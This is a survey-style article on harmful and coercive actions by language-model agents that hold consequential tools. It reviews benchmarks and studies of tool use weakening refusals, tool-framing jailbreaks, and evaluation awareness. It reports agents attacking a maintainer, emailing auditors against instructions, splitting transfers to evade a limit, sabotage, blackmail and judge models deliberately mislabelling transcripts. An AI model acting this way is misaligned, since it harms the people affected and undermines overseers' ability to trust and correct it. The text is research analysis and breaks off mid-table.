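# Harmful and coercive actions by language-model agents with access to consequential tools

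## What it means for an agent to authorise harm

A language-model agent is a language model that software runs in a loop, so that the model can act on other systems, see the results and act again. It acts through tools, which are programs it can call to do things like search the web or change a database record. Companies and private users now give agents tools that move money, delete data and publish text under someone's name, and researchers have put agents in simulations where the tools order military strikes. An agent with such tools can hurt people whether or not anyone ordered it to. Most of the evidence on how often this happens comes from simulations, and the numbers mean little unless readers know what the experimenters counted as harm and what had to happen between the agent's action and the result.

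### How a tool call works

A language model produces only text. To let it act, a developer writes a list of tools and sends it to the model with the user's request. Each entry gives the tool's name, a plain-language description of what it does, and the arguments it needs. In its developer guide *Function calling*, OpenAI gives the example of a weather tool with one argument, the location, and also mentions a tool that issues refunds for lost orders. The software adds this list to the text the model reads along with the conversation, so each tool reaches the model as a few lines of description.

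When a user asks about the weather in Paris, the model can reply with a tool call, which is a structured request containing the tool's name and the argument "Paris". The request has no effect until the developer's software acts on it. Anthropic's *How tool use works* states that the model "never runs anything on its own". The software fetches the weather and adds the result (25 degrees, in OpenAI's example) to the conversation. The model then reads the result and writes either an answer or another tool call. This repeats until the model makes no more calls.

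The steps are the same for the refund tool as for the weather tool. A refund of 20 dollars and a refund of 20000 dollars differ by three characters in the request. Before the request is executed, the developer's software can refuse it, cap the amount or ask a person. The developer doesn't always have this chance, because Anthropic runs some tools, such as web search, on its own servers, and the developer usually sees those calls only after they have finished.

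### Who does the harm, and who permitted it

A consequential tool is one whose use can seriously harm people, property or systems, or is hard to undo. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published rules for how its models should behave, gives sending an email and deleting a file as examples of tool calls that are hard to reverse. A consequential tool need not look dangerous, since the same email tool can confirm a lunch date or deliver a threat. Sending the threat would be a coercive action, which means threatening or penalising someone to change what they do.

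This has already happened outside simulations. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) describes the MJ Rathbun incident, in which an agent ran on OpenClaw, software that gives agents broad permissions for personal use. A maintainer of matplotlib, a code library for drawing charts, rejected a change the agent had submitted. The agent then tried to make him reverse the decision by publishing a personal attack on him, which required no consequential tool other than the ability to publish a post.

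Whether an agent overstepped depends on what its principal had allowed it to do. The principal is the person or organisation on whose behalf the agent acts, and the agent's scope is the set of actions the principal has permitted. An agent can have several principals. Anthropic uses the word for itself, the operators who build on its models and the end users. OpenAI ranks instructions from much the same parties, putting its own first, then the developer's, then the user's. Under OpenAI's rules, instructions in a tool's output, such as the text of a web page, have no authority unless one of those parties has granted them some. Scope is usually vaguer than this ranking, because people rarely list what they permit. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, OpenAI expects agents to fill in the details of a loose instruction while keeping real-world side effects under control.

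An agent authorises harm when it decides that a harmful action goes ahead, whether it executes the action, orders it or approves somebody else's request. If a landlord tells the agent that runs his building to turn off the heating in one flat until the tenant pays, and the agent sends the command, it has executed the harm itself. Now suppose a bank's agent checks requests to close accounts and approves a mistaken request from another program. The agent didn't close the account itself, but its approval left the customer unable to get at her money. In an example from OpenAI, a user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files, which exceeds what the user permitted.

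These cases call for different remedies, though they are easy to confuse. The landlord's agent did what he ordered, so an agent that followed instructions more faithfully would do the same thing. The owner of the desktop did need an agent that followed instructions more faithfully. Whether an action was permitted is also a separate question from who carried it out. If the bank had told its agent to pass every closure to a member of staff, answering "approved" was outside the agent's scope as well as harmful.

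Lynch and colleagues call it harmful compliance when a model carries out a harmful request, and agentic misalignment when it pursues a motive of its own against the user's instructions. One of their simulations produced both from the same model. They put GPT-5.5, an OpenAI model, on the laptop of a fictional founder who was winding up his company. In one run, he asked it to remove the record of a $35,000 transfer to himself from the company's accounts, and it did. In another, it found the evidence, ignored his order to stop and wrote to warn the investors. Lynch and colleagues disagree with the decision to warn the investors, though many people would support it. They argue that an agent can be wrong about its user's guilt, that such a message can't be taken back, and that the agent could have refused to keep helping.

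### Attempts, effects and some arithmetic

A model's capability is what it can do, and its propensity is how likely it is to take a harmful action it can take. *PropensityBench* (Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by giving an agent two simulated tools that would finish the same job, one of them harmful, so that choosing the harmful one doesn't depend on skill. The distinction matters more when a model has tools, because a tool can supply a capability the model lacks. A model that can't write working attack software may still be able to call a function that launches it.

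The attempt rate is the share of runs in which the agent tries the harmful action, even if something stops it, and the effect rate is the share in which it completes the action. In another simulation by Lynch and colleagues, Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, tried to email confidential details of a safety test to outside auditors after the simulated company's leadership had told it to drop the matter. The mail system blocked the message, so that run counts towards the attempt rate for emailing the auditors but not the effect rate.

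For an agent that holds a given tool, the chance of harm in one run is the product of two factors:

P(harm) = P(attempt | tool held) × P(not stopped | attempt)

The vertical bar means "given that". Suppose, for illustration, that the agent attempts the harmful action in 4% of runs and the safeguards miss 25% of attempts. Then P(harm) = 0.04 × 0.25 = 0.01, or 1% per run. If the agent does 200 such runs and they are independent, the chance that none of them causes harm is 0.99 to the power of 200, or about 13%, so the chance of at least one harm is about 87%.

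Training a model to refuse, or giving it clearer instructions, works on the first factor. A spending cap or a mail filter works on the second, and so does an approval step, where a person or another system must agree before the software executes a call. Least privilege, the rule that an agent holds only the permissions its current task needs, takes away the condition itself: without the tool there is no attempt by way of that tool. (A backup changes neither factor. It makes the harm smaller.)

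Halving either the attempt rate or the share of attempts that get past the safeguards halves the chance of harm in a single run, but it reduces the chance of harm over many runs by less. At 0.5% per run, the chance of at least one harm in 200 runs is still about 63%. To bring it below 5% with the attempt rate left at 4%, the safeguards would have to stop more than 99.3% of attempts.

Real runs are not independent. The same model is used repeatedly in similar situations, so harms will tend to cluster. The expected number is still two in 200 runs, but the chance of at least one is lower than 87%, and a set of runs with one harm is more likely to have several than if the runs were independent.

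The factors also influence each other. Experiments suggest that just having an executable tool changes what a model does, so an attempt rate measured in chat cannot be applied to an agent with tools. An agent that is blocked may also try another route. After the mail system blocked Claude Opus 4.5, the model gave the evidence to a hesitant employee and drafted a question for her, which she posted in a channel where the model could not post. The formula holds only if "not stopped" covers every route to the harm, including those nobody thought to guard.

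### How researchers test for it

Testing whether an agent will wipe a company's records could destroy real data, so researchers build simulated tools. These have names, descriptions and arguments like any other tool, but calling them has no real effect. *AgentHarm* (Andriushchenko, Souly and colleagues, 2025) describes an early benchmark of this kind, first released in 2024 and now mainly of historical interest. It has 110 openly malicious tasks, such as ordering a forged passport, and scores agents mostly with fixed checks on their tool calls. Many leading models of the time, now long out of date, went along with a large share of the tasks without any trick to get round their safety training.

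More recent work often places the agent in a full simulated scenario. Lynch and colleagues use Petri, a program in which a second model, the auditor, plays the people the agent deals with. The auditor runs each scenario 20 times per model, and a third model, GPT-5.5, then sorts every transcript into a category such as "covert sabotage" or "compliant". Since the scenarios seldom include all the safeguards of a real company, the results are mostly an estimate of the attempt rate.

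With only 20 runs, an agent with the invented 4% attempt rate from above would make no attempt about 44% of the time. Lynch and colleagues report a 95% confidence interval using Wilson's formula, which works well for small samples. For a result of zero in 20, the upper end of that interval is about 16%. They say that 20 runs can show that a behaviour recurs in a model but can't rank the models.

The interval also leaves out the judge's mistakes, and a judge may also mislabel transcripts on purpose. In a separate experiment, Lynch and colleagues gave judge models transcripts in which Claude Sonnet 4.6 had refused an operator's instruction on ethical grounds, and asked whether it had followed the instruction. The correct answer was "no". When the prompt added that a "no" would help train such refusals out of future models, Claude Mythos Preview gave the wrong label in 85.6% of 90 calls. When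 the prompt said instead that a "yes" would have this effect, the figure fell to 16.7%. GPT-5.5 gave the wrong label in 11.1% of calls under the first prompt. The transcripts touched on values that Claude models tend to defend, so the results are not a fair comparison between companies, but they are a good reason to have people read some of the transcripts, as Lynch and colleagues did. Where the harm consists of a single tool call, a few lines of code can check the log for it without a judge.

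### Two standing doubts

A model may notice that it is being tested. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models transcripts of tests and of real use and asked which were which. The models scored between 0.76 and 0.89 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. In each of the three commercial families the newest model scored highest, so there is little reason to expect current models to do worse. The benchmark measures whether models can tell the difference when asked, not whether they consider this unprompted and act on it.

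The evidence is mixed on whether models behave better when they recognise a test. Lynch and colleagues cite an experiment in which Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a chance to blackmail someone. When researchers suppressed the model's internal representations of being in a test, its blackmail rate rose from 0% to about 7%, so the ordinary test had understated the model's tendency to blackmail in that scenario. *Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) reviews earlier studies that associate remarks such as "this appears to be a test" with more refusals and inflated safety scores. However, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites Knecht and colleagues, who found that such remarks have little effect on what reasoning models do.

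Li and colleagues point out that the bias could even run the other way, since a model that takes the scene for a simulation may behave badly because it thinks nothing is at stake. In a sabotage scenario by Lynch and colleagues, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro voiced a suspicion of being in a test more often than any other model (12 of 20 runs) and also secretly sabotaged the work most often. It sabotaged the work in 7 of those 12 runs and in 4 of the other 8, but these are far too few runs to show whether suspicion affected its behaviour.

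Researchers also cannot solve the problem by discarding the transcripts in which the model voices suspicion. In *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*, Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) examined the internal representations of six openly available models. All six represented the difference between test and real use, but at least 93.9% of each model's outputs contained no sign of it. What a model said about being in a test had little relation to what it represented. The paper also mentions an outside evaluator who declined to give a verdict on one leading model's alignment because the model spoke of being in a test too often for the results to be reliable.

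The other doubt concerns where the scenarios come from. Researchers often write a scene, run it, and revise it until some model fails. Lynch and colleagues say that they searched for failures in this way and tuned scenes against particular models, so a low rate for another model may only mean that nobody tuned a scene against it. A failure found this way proves that the behaviour can occur, but the measured rate is only the attempt rate in that one situation. Estimating the rate in real use also requires knowing how often the situation comes up. Suppose (invented numbers again) that an agent attempts the harm in half of the runs of a scenario, and that something like the scenario arises in one of every 10,000 real tasks. The agent would then attempt the harm about once in 20,000 tasks. A single user would probably never see an attempt, but a company that runs a million tasks would see about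 fifty.

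## How an executable tool changes what a model does

In 2026, several groups of researchers tested whether models that refuse harmful requests in an ordinary chat also refuse when they have tools to carry them out. All of them found that models refuse less reliably with tools. Chat refusals are easier to measure, but they are therefore an unreliable guide to an agent's attempt rate. A model that refuses 95% of the time in chat may attempt the harmful action more than 5% of the time when it has tools. The drop in refusals ranges from about 2 to 84 percentage points, and it is hard to tell how much of it the tools themselves cause.

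### A bank with a $1,000 limit

*The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) makes the comparison in a simulated bank. A program keeps the account balances, and the agent has one tool that transfers money and another that writes to a log file. The bank's policy limits each transfer to $1,000 and bans structuring, which means splitting a large payment into smaller ones to stay under the limit. Code can check for violations without a judge.

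The models received the same prompts and policy in three conditions. In the first, they had no tools and could only violate the policy in text, such as by recommending a way around the limit. In the second, they had the tools, and the bank recorded prohibited transfers but let them go through, which gives an effect rate. In the third, they had the tools, but the bank blocked prohibited transfers, which gives an attempt rate.

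The prompts were ordinary requests, not attacks. Besides a baseline set, Yu and colleagues wrote four sets that each add a difficulty: the prompt describes the transfer as an internal adjustment (ambiguity), requires some arithmetic first (complexity), claims administrative authority, or describes an emergency (utility). They ran 50 prompts per set and condition on two open models, Meta's Llama 3.1 70B and Mistral 7B, for a total of 1,500 runs. The table shows the share of runs with tools in which the model attempted or completed a prohibited transfer, with 95% margins of error in percentage points.

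| Prompt set | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 63% ± 8.8 | 0% |
| Ambiguity | 85% ± 6.4 | 76% ± 8.1 |
| Complexity | 82% ± 6.9 | 57% ± 9.2 |
| Authority | 44% ± 9.3 | 26% ± 8.0 |
| Utility | 12% ± 4.2 | 18% ± 6.5 |

One request that led to these violations was to transfer $2,000 to Account B. The prompt mentioned the $1,000 limit and described the payment as an internal correction. Without tools, the model refused and cited the limit. With tools and no blocking, it said it would make two separate transactions and sent $1,000 twice. Each payment was within the limit, but splitting the transfer to get around the limit was structuring. A limit on the running total would have caught the second payment. With blocking, the model tried to send the full $2,000 in a single call, and the bank stopped it.

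### Did the tools cause the violations?

Yu and colleagues conclude that access to tools causes the violations, partly because prohibited transfers rose from 0% without tools to as much as 85% with them. But a model without a transfer tool can't make a prohibited transfer, so the 0% was guaranteed. The meaningful comparison is between breaking the policy in words and in action.

Llama never broke the policy in text, so its violations with tools are a real change. According to the abstract, Mistral was also perfectly compliant in text, but the results section reports verbal violations in 2% of the authority prompts, 18% of the complexity prompts and 18% of the utility prompts. With tools, Mistral made or attempted prohibited transfers in 18% of the utility prompts as well, so tools did not change its violation rate in these emergencies. Llama's perfect record in text is weaker evidence than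 it seems, because a model that cannot transfer money gives up nothing by declining to do so.

Yu and colleagues state that the agent sees the same observations in both conditions with tools, and they ran the models at temperature zero, a setting that makes a model pick the most likely next word every time. The first move should therefore be the same in both conditions. But in the $2,000 example, before the bank had blocked anything, the model split the payment in one condition and sent it whole in the other, so something in the input or the computation must have differed.

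The attempt and effect rates are also inconsistent. For Llama on the complexity prompts, Yu and colleagues report an attempt rate of 82% when the bank blocked violations and an effect rate of 41% when it let them through. The two rates should be about equal, because nothing was blocked in the second condition, yet Yu and colleagues take the difference as evidence that guardrails hide many violations.

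The gap may instead reflect only the experimenters' decision to block attempts in half of the runs. The paper gives the sample size for this comparison as 100 and elsewhere as 50 per condition. Since 41% of 50 isn't a whole number of runs, the 100 probably combines both conditions with tools. If Llama attempted a violation in 41 of the 50 runs in each condition, there would be 82 attempts out of 100 but only 41 completed violations, because the bank blocked the other 41. This is a guess, but it reproduces both figures exactly.

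Some of the violations may also be mistakes. The complexity prompts require arithmetic, and when Yu and colleagues read Mistral's verbal violations, they found that most came from misunderstanding the rule. The added difficulties also didn't consistently increase violations, since Llama broke the rules in 63% of the baseline runs and only 12% of the emergencies. The experiment shows that a model can cite a rule in chat and break it with a tool, but it covers only one task and two models from 2023 and 2024, so it doesn't establish how often current models do this or that the tool alone is responsible.

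### The same request in two forms

*Tool-Framing Bypasses LLM Safety*, a paper from the machine-learning conference ICML 2026, covers a much wider range of harms, testing 1,040 pairs of prompts in 13 categories. Both prompts in a pair express the same harmful intent, one directly and the other as a series of tool calls. GPT-OSS-20b, an open model from OpenAI, refused 85.2% of the direct requests and 45.0% of the tool versions. DeepSeek-Chat's refusals fell from 76.9% to 46.3%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 80.7% to 69.9%.

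These figures are for "agent-primed conditions", a term the study's abstract does not define. It probably means that the model first read a prompt describing it as an agent with tools. If both versions of a request came with that prompt, the drop measures the effect of the wording. If only the tool version did, the drop also includes the effect of describing the model as an agent.

Compliance varied widely with the type of harm. Models complied with more than half of the tool versions for harms like fraud and discrimination, but their refusal rates for hate speech stayed high. This makes sense because the wording of hate speech is itself harmful, while a fraud can consist of steps that each look like office work. It also suggests a problem with the study's design, since breaking a request into innocent-looking steps may simply make the harm harder to notice. A judge model found that the two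 versions meant the same thing in at least 98.9% of cases, but comparing two versions is easier than recognizing the harm from the tool version alone.

Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Behavior Beyond Text*, count only the requests that a model refused in chat, and measure how many of those end in an unsafe tool call when the model has tools:

divergence = (requests refused in chat that lead to an unsafe call with tools) / (requests refused in chat)

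A low refusal rate doesn't by itself raise or lower the divergence. The study used 2,304 prompts set in finance, healthcare, education and law, and 20 fixed checks to decide whether a tool call was unsafe, for example because the approval field was empty. The divergence was 52% for Qwen3-14B, 29% for Mistral 7B, 23% for Llama 3.1 70B, 13% for Gemma 3 27B and 10% for Command R 7B. Adding jailbreak-style pressure to the tool prompts raised the divergence noticeably only in Qwen and Mistral.

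Command R seems to have been safer mainly because it used tools less often. It called a tool for only 11% of the harmful requests, and every one of those calls was unsafe. It also called a tool for only 40% of the harmless requests, compared with 83% for Llama.

The prompts with tools also name specific tools, while the chat prompts don't, so this experiment again changes the wording along with the tools. Any two wordings of a borderline request would produce some divergence, because a model may refuse one and accept the other.

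### Refusing and acting in the same run

In the experiments above, the refusal and the action happen in different runs. In *Mind the GAP*, Cartagena and Teixeira (2026) looked for both in the same run. They gave six commercial and open models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.2, tools for accessing sensitive records, and counted the runs in which the model made a forbidden call and then refused in its final message. All six models sometimes did this, and there were 219 such cases even when the system prompt (the developer's standing instructions) told the model to check that each action was authorised. When the system prompt instead encouraged tool use, 79% of GPT-5.2's refusals came with a forbidden call, compared with 7% of Claude's.

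Cartagena and Teixeira judge refusal by the final message, which the model writes after all its tool calls, so a run that counts as both refusing and acting doesn't necessarily show a model saying no while doing the thing anyway. A model that opens a file, sees private data and then declines to pass it on would count as both, though its behaviour is not especially contradictory. In a third of the runs, software also blocked the forbidden calls. A model whose call has just failed may well finish by writing that it can't help, and this would count as a refusal. Five of the seven scenarios also use jailbreak techniques, so the rates don't apply to ordinary requests.

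In the benchmark, the tool call itself is harmful because it reaches records the model has no permission to open. A company that read only the final messages would believe its agent had behaved well. Measuring how often an agent attempts such calls therefore requires a log of its tool calls.

### A smaller effect in newer models

The largest effects come from small or older models. In *MLLMs Fail to Refuse when Using Tools Agentically*, Takehi, Hachiuma and colleagues (2026) tested 11 models that read both images and text, including Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. Each request paired a harmful question with a picture. In one condition the models answered directly, and in the other they could first zoom in, label objects, extract text or run code on the image.

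Every model refused fewer harmful requests when it had tools. The share of harmful requests that the models failed to refuse rose by 2.3 percentage points for GPT-5.4 (from 14.6% to 16.8%, with the difference calculated before rounding), 4.7 for Claude Opus 4.7 and 12.6 for GLM-5V-Turbo, the largest increase. To separate the effect of the tools from that of the prompt's wording, Takehi and colleagues then ran five commercial models with and without tools, under both a short prompt and a longer structured one. Tools raised the failure rate by 3.8 points under the short prompt and 4.2 under the long one, while the choice of prompt changed it by at most 0.5.

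These tools can't hurt anyone, and the final answer is always text, so the experiment is weak evidence of how often a model would move money or delete records. The results do indicate that refusals weaken even when the tools don't offer a harmful action, so the chance to carry out the harm can't be the whole explanation. The gap may be smaller in newer models than in older ones, but the tasks are too different to be sure. A recent model can still have a sizeable gap. In a separate comparison, Google's own image-tool version of Gemini 3 Flash failed to refuse 48.2% of the time, against 33.1% for the ordinary model.

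### Showing a tool and asking for its use

An agent's prompt usually describes the model as an agent, lists the tools and asks for action all at once. Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) added these one at a time in *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*. They point out that Yu and colleagues did not test a model that could see the tools but was told to reply in conversation, and so couldn't separate the effect of seeing a tool from that of acting through it.

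The experiment took harmful tasks from the AgentHarm benchmark and varied only the system prompt and a closing instruction. It used three wordings of each closing instruction and averaged the results, so that they would not depend on one phrasing. The table gives the percentage of harmful requests that each of eight open models refused.

| Model | Chat, no tools | Agent prompt, no tools | Tools shown, prose requested | Tools shown, action requested |
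|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 94.1 | 96.3 | 55.1 | 9.6 |
| Qwen3 32B | 96.8 | 96.9 | 81.1 | 29.5 |
| Ministral 3 8B | 72.5 | 80.6 | 64.2 | 45.4 |
| Qwen3 8B | 97.1 | 99.0 | 78.7 | 53.7 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 89.2 | 97.4 | 71.5 | 60.7 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 94.5 | 92.1 | 85.7 | 67.3 |
| Gemma 4 12B | 93.5 | 94.0 | 87.1 | 78.0 |
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.8 | 98.1 | 88.9 | 79.4 |

The agent prompt, which encourages tool use, had little effect when it came with no tools. Refusals fell in all eight models once the tools were visible, even though the closing instruction asked for an answer in ordinary English. They fell further when the instruction asked the model to act. Showing the tools accounts for 23% to 62% of the total drop. The share is 35% to 88% in another version, where Rodríguez and colleagues kept a line in the agent prompt that tells the model to make a tool call, contradicting the request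 for prose.

Refusal rates in chat poorly predicted refusal rates when models had tools and an instruction to act. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 4 31B both refused about 94% of the requests in chat, but with tools and the instruction, one refused 10% and the other 67%.

This is the cleanest of the designs, but its scoring method changes at the same step where refusals start to fall. In the two columns without tools, a judge model classified the text as a refusal or not. In the two columns with tools, a program checked for calls to the functions that the harmful task requires. This change could bias the result in either direction. The program might miss a model that complies in prose, and it might count as complying a model that makes the first call but would have refused the next. Rodríguez and colleagues acknowledge that the different criteria may explain part of the gap. Scoring might account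 for the 6 points that Gemma 4 12B lost when the tools appeared, but a drop of 84 points, as in Llama 3.1 8B, is hard to attribute to it.

The experiment was also run with the models' extended reasoning switched off where possible, so it doesn't show whether the gap closes or widens when models reason at length before acting, as many agents now do.

### What changes inside the model

A model might comply because the tools stop it from recognising the harm, or it might recognise the harm and act anyway. With open models, researchers can look for the difference in the activations, the numbers that a model computes on its way to each word. They average the activations over many harmful requests, do the same for harmless ones, and take the difference:

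r = (mean for harmful requests − mean for harmless requests), scaled to length 1

For a new request with activations x, the score x · r measures how far the request lies towards the harmful side. The direction r is usually judged by the probability that a randomly chosen harmful request scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one, so guessing again gives 0.5.

Rodríguez and colleagues computed r from chat prompts and applied it to prompts with tools. It still separated harmful from harmless requests, with values between 0.76 and 0.91 depending on the model, compared with 0.81 to 0.95 on the chat prompts. So the models still distinguished harmful requests when they had tools, but the score at which a model refused half the time was higher in every model than in chat, where five of the eight models were more likely than not to refuse even the mildest harmful requests in the set. Among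 the third of requests with the lowest harm scores, refusal rates in chat and with tools differed by 43 to 98 percentage points.

The two settings also seem to rely on partly different neurons. In the seven models with a standard architecture, Rodríguez and colleagues disabled the neurons that contributed most to the harm score in one setting and measured the effect in both. Disabling a setting's own neurons reduced its harm score more than disabling the other setting's neurons. (The pattern did not appear consistently for attention heads, another component of these models.)

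Refusals were also easier to overcome when the model had tools. Rodríguez and colleagues took requests that a model refused both with tools and in chat, then searched automatically for small prompt changes that would overcome each refusal. Within 40 steps, the search overcame all of Llama 3.1 70B's refusals with tools and 25% of Gemma 4 31B's. It overcame none of either model's refusals in chat.

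Gupta and colleagues computed a similar direction and found that tools weakened the signal in all of their five models except Llama 3.1 70B. In all five, a weaker signal predicted an unsafe call. Resetting the signal to its value in the matching chat prompt removed only 13% to 34% of the unsafe calls in four of the models, which suggests that the weak signal is not the whole cause. It removed 90% in Gemma 3 27B, but that model had few unsafe calls to begin with. When an unsafe call disappeared, it was usually because the model made no call. Of the calls the models still made, 80% to 96% were unsafe. The signal seems to affect whether a model acts much more than which action it takes.

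### Why words and actions come apart

The most common explanation is that developers teach models to refuse mainly in conversation. A model trained this way would learn to write a refusal when it detects harm, without learning to withhold a tool call. The internal findings fit this explanation well, since the models detect the harm but fail to act on it. The variation between models also fits, if some developers include tool use in their safety training and others don't. But none of these experiments trained a model to refuse in tool calls and then checked whether the gap closed. Rodríguez and colleagues say they can't tell whether the gap comes from the initial training on text, from later training in following instructions, safety or tool use, or from some combination.

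Format is another possible cause, and researchers have tested this one by varying the prompt. Developers normally describe tools to a model in JSON, a notation of nested brackets and labelled fields. In *Tool Specifications Matter*, Pan, Yang and colleagues (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B, which refused 58% of a set of harmful requests in chat and 3% as an agent. They added the parts of the agent prompt one by one and measured how well a direction computed from chat separated harmful from harmless requests. The score fell from 0.93 in chat to 0.74 with the full agent prompt, and the tool descriptions caused most of the decline. A chat prompt padded to the same length scored 0.92, so length did not explain the decline.

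Pan and colleagues then rewrote the tool descriptions as plain text, keeping the names, functions and meanings of the arguments, and the value recovered to 0.89. When they kept the JSON but replaced the meaningful words with invented ones, the value stayed at 0.78. Two other small models gave similar results. The researchers also adjusted Llama's activations to cancel the average effect of the JSON format, without changing the prompt. With a moderate adjustment, refusals rose from 5% to 47.5% and harmful calls fell from 95% to 45%. A stronger adjustment mostly produced gibberish.

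The evidence that the format of tool descriptions matters is good for small open models but much weaker for commercial ones. Pan and colleagues built a safeguard in which the model first judges a request using plain-text tool descriptions, and compared it with an otherwise identical safeguard that kept the JSON. Llama 3.1 8B refused 6% of harmful requests with the JSON version and 72% with the plain-text version. The plain-text version raised refusals only from 70.5% to 79.5% for Gemini 3.1 Flash, and lowered them from 66.4% to 57.4% for GPT-5.4 mini, although GPT-5.4 mini still handled more requests correctly overall with plain text when harmless requests were also counted. Pan and colleagues raise the possibility that training in tool use teaches models to associate JSON descriptions with taking action, in which case the effect of format would itself be a result of training.

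A model may also read a list of tools as a request to act, because people rarely give an assistant a tool they don't want it to use. The results of Rodríguez and colleagues support this in part. An explicit request for action reduced refusals in every model, but encouragement to use tools had almost no effect when no tools were available.

Evidence on the effect of system prompts is mixed. In Gupta and colleagues' experiment, safety reminders reduced the divergence in all five models, including from 37% to 11% in Llama 3.1 70B and from 63% to 39% in Qwen3-14B. This is the expected result if the problem is how the model interprets its instructions. Encouraging tool use should then increase the divergence, and it did in Mistral 7B (from 25% to 49%) and Command R 7B, but the divergence fell slightly or moderately in the other three models. Cartagena and Teixeira found that when they told DeepSeek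 V3.2 to use its tools freely, the share of runs without a forbidden call rose from 21% to 50%, mainly because the model called its tools less. They have no explanation for this.

Perhaps models have a general tendency to call whatever tool is available. Paturi, Kenzhebayev and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Get in the Way*, provide a test of this that involves no harm. They asked six models 500 easy questions, such as the name of Australia's capital, first without tools and then with a related tool that couldn't answer the question. If models had a strong tendency to call tools, they would often call the useless one.

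The six models called the tool in only about a quarter of the trials, and Llama 3.3 70B, which used it 76% of the time, made just over half of those calls. But with the tool available, the models' share of correct answers fell from 98.2% to 63.5%. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite called the tool in fewer than 8% of trials, yet its share of correct answers dropped from 99.4% to 23.4%. For instance, it could identify an anemometer, the instrument that measures wind speed, when it had no tools, but when it had a weather tool it replied that it could only provide weather information. GPT-OSS 20B and Grok 4.1 Fast were almost unaffected.

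So the experiment offers little support for a general tendency to use tools, except in Llama 3.3 70B. That exception matters because the alarming figures from the simulated bank come mostly from Llama 3.1 70B, an earlier model in the same series. The test is also limited because the tool was useless for the question. In a harmful task, the tool is usually the obvious way to do what the user wants, so the tendency may be stronger there.

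Paturi and colleagues suggest that some models treat their tools as limits on what they may answer. A short addition to the system prompt, explaining that the tools were optional and did not limit the model's general knowledge, restored most of the lost answers. The same misunderstanding may contribute to harmful compliance. If a model treats its tool list as a description of its job, it might refuse questions outside that job and accept requests within it too readily. No experiment has tested this link, and Pan and colleagues' result is evidence against it, since plain-text descriptions define the same job as the JSON but did much less damage.

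Long runs may also make failures more likely. Takehi and colleagues propose that as the results of tool calls accumulate, the model loses track of the original request's harmful purpose. They found more failures in runs with more tool calls, but this is weak evidence, because a model that refuses immediately has no reason to call a tool. In a better test, they repeated the request and the image just before the final answer, which reduced failures by 7.6% on average. What the tool returned mattered little, since replacing the zoom tool with a fake that returned the original picture barely changed the failure rate (34.2% against 34.0%).

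Finally, a model may assume that something else will stop it. In one of Cartagena and Teixeira's runs, Claude Sonnet 4.5 received a prompt designed to talk it out of its safety rules. In its reasoning, the model identified the manipulation and resolved not to go along with it. It then decided that the tools' own access controls could determine whether the user had permission, and requested four passwords and keys to live systems. The software blocked the requests, but the same calls would have succeeded in the runs without blocking. A rough keyword search suggested that Claude recognised the risk in 222 of the 254 runs in which it made a forbidden call. An agent that counts on safeguards when deciding to act may make the same call where none are installed.

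## Choosing a harmful tool when a safer one is available

An agent can do harm without receiving a harmful request. It may have an ordinary task and several tools that could complete it, one of which would hurt someone or use far more power than the task needs. Three benchmarks released since November 2025 test agents in this situation. Many of the agents picked the worse tool, but the rates range from under 2% to 98%. Much of that variation seems to depend on whether the better tool worked and whether the agent could stop.

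### A simple model of the choice

Economists often model a choice among a few options by giving each one a score, u, for how attractive it is. The probability of choosing option i is then

P(i) = exp(u_i) / (sum of exp(u) over all the options)

where exp(u) is about 2.718 raised to the power u. Raising an option's score by 1 multiplies its odds against each of the others by about 2.7.

Suppose an energy supplier's agent is trying to collect an unpaid bill. It can offer the customer a payment plan (u = 2), do nothing (u = 1) or threaten to cut off her heating (u = 0). The table shows how often it would make the threat. The numbers are invented, and the formula is an illustration, not a finding about language models.

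| Situation | Share of runs with a threat |
|---|---|
| All three options, no pressure | 9% |
| Pressure to collect raises the threat's u to 2 | 42% |
| Same pressure, plus a second safe tool with u = 2 | 30% |
| The agent has no tool for making the threat | 0% |
| No pressure, but the payment-plan tool breaks and drops out | 27% |

Threats become three times as common in the last row, although the threat itself is no more attractive than before. This matters because in all three benchmarks the safe option either fails or hinders the goal the agent was given.

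A well-known weakness of the formula is that it treats every new option as a real alternative. It therefore predicts that adding a second safe tool will make the agent choose the threat less often, even if that tool is nearly a copy of the first. If both payment-plan tools depend on the same broken server, the second doesn't help and the 30% estimate is too optimistic.

Agents choose tools more than once in a run, so a small chance of harm on each turn adds up, just as it does over many runs. If an agent had a 9% chance of making a threat on each turn, and the turns were independent, it would make at least one threat in 68% of 12-turn runs. A benchmark that counts a run as harmful if the agent ever picks the harmful tool will therefore tend to report higher rates for longer runs.

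### A safe tool that always fails

Sehwag and colleagues released PropensityBench in November 2025 and presented it at the machine-learning conference ICLR 2026. Its 979 scenarios cover four domains: cybersecurity, biosecurity, chemical security and self-proliferation, which includes an agent copying itself or dominating other agents. Each scenario is paired with each of six kinds of pressure, making 5,874 tasks.

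In each task, the agent has a job to finish, a permitted tool and a forbidden one. The system prompt names the forbidden tool and describes the damage it would do. Sehwag and colleagues also tell the agent that both tools achieve the same result. But every valid call to the permitted tool returns an error, with an explanation that the fault lies in the software behind the tool, not in the agent's call.

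The agent has up to 12 turns to deal with this. It then receives a message that raises the pressure, for example with a closer deadline, larger financial losses or talk of replacing the agent, and gets up to 12 more turns. There are twelve such messages, starting with an automated notice and then coming from increasingly senior people, up to senior executives. The next message arrives even if the agent gives up. The run ends when the agent calls the forbidden tool or when the messages run out, after at most 156 turns.

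The table shows the percentage of tasks in which each model called the forbidden tool.

| Model | No pressure | With pressure | With pressure and a harmless tool name |
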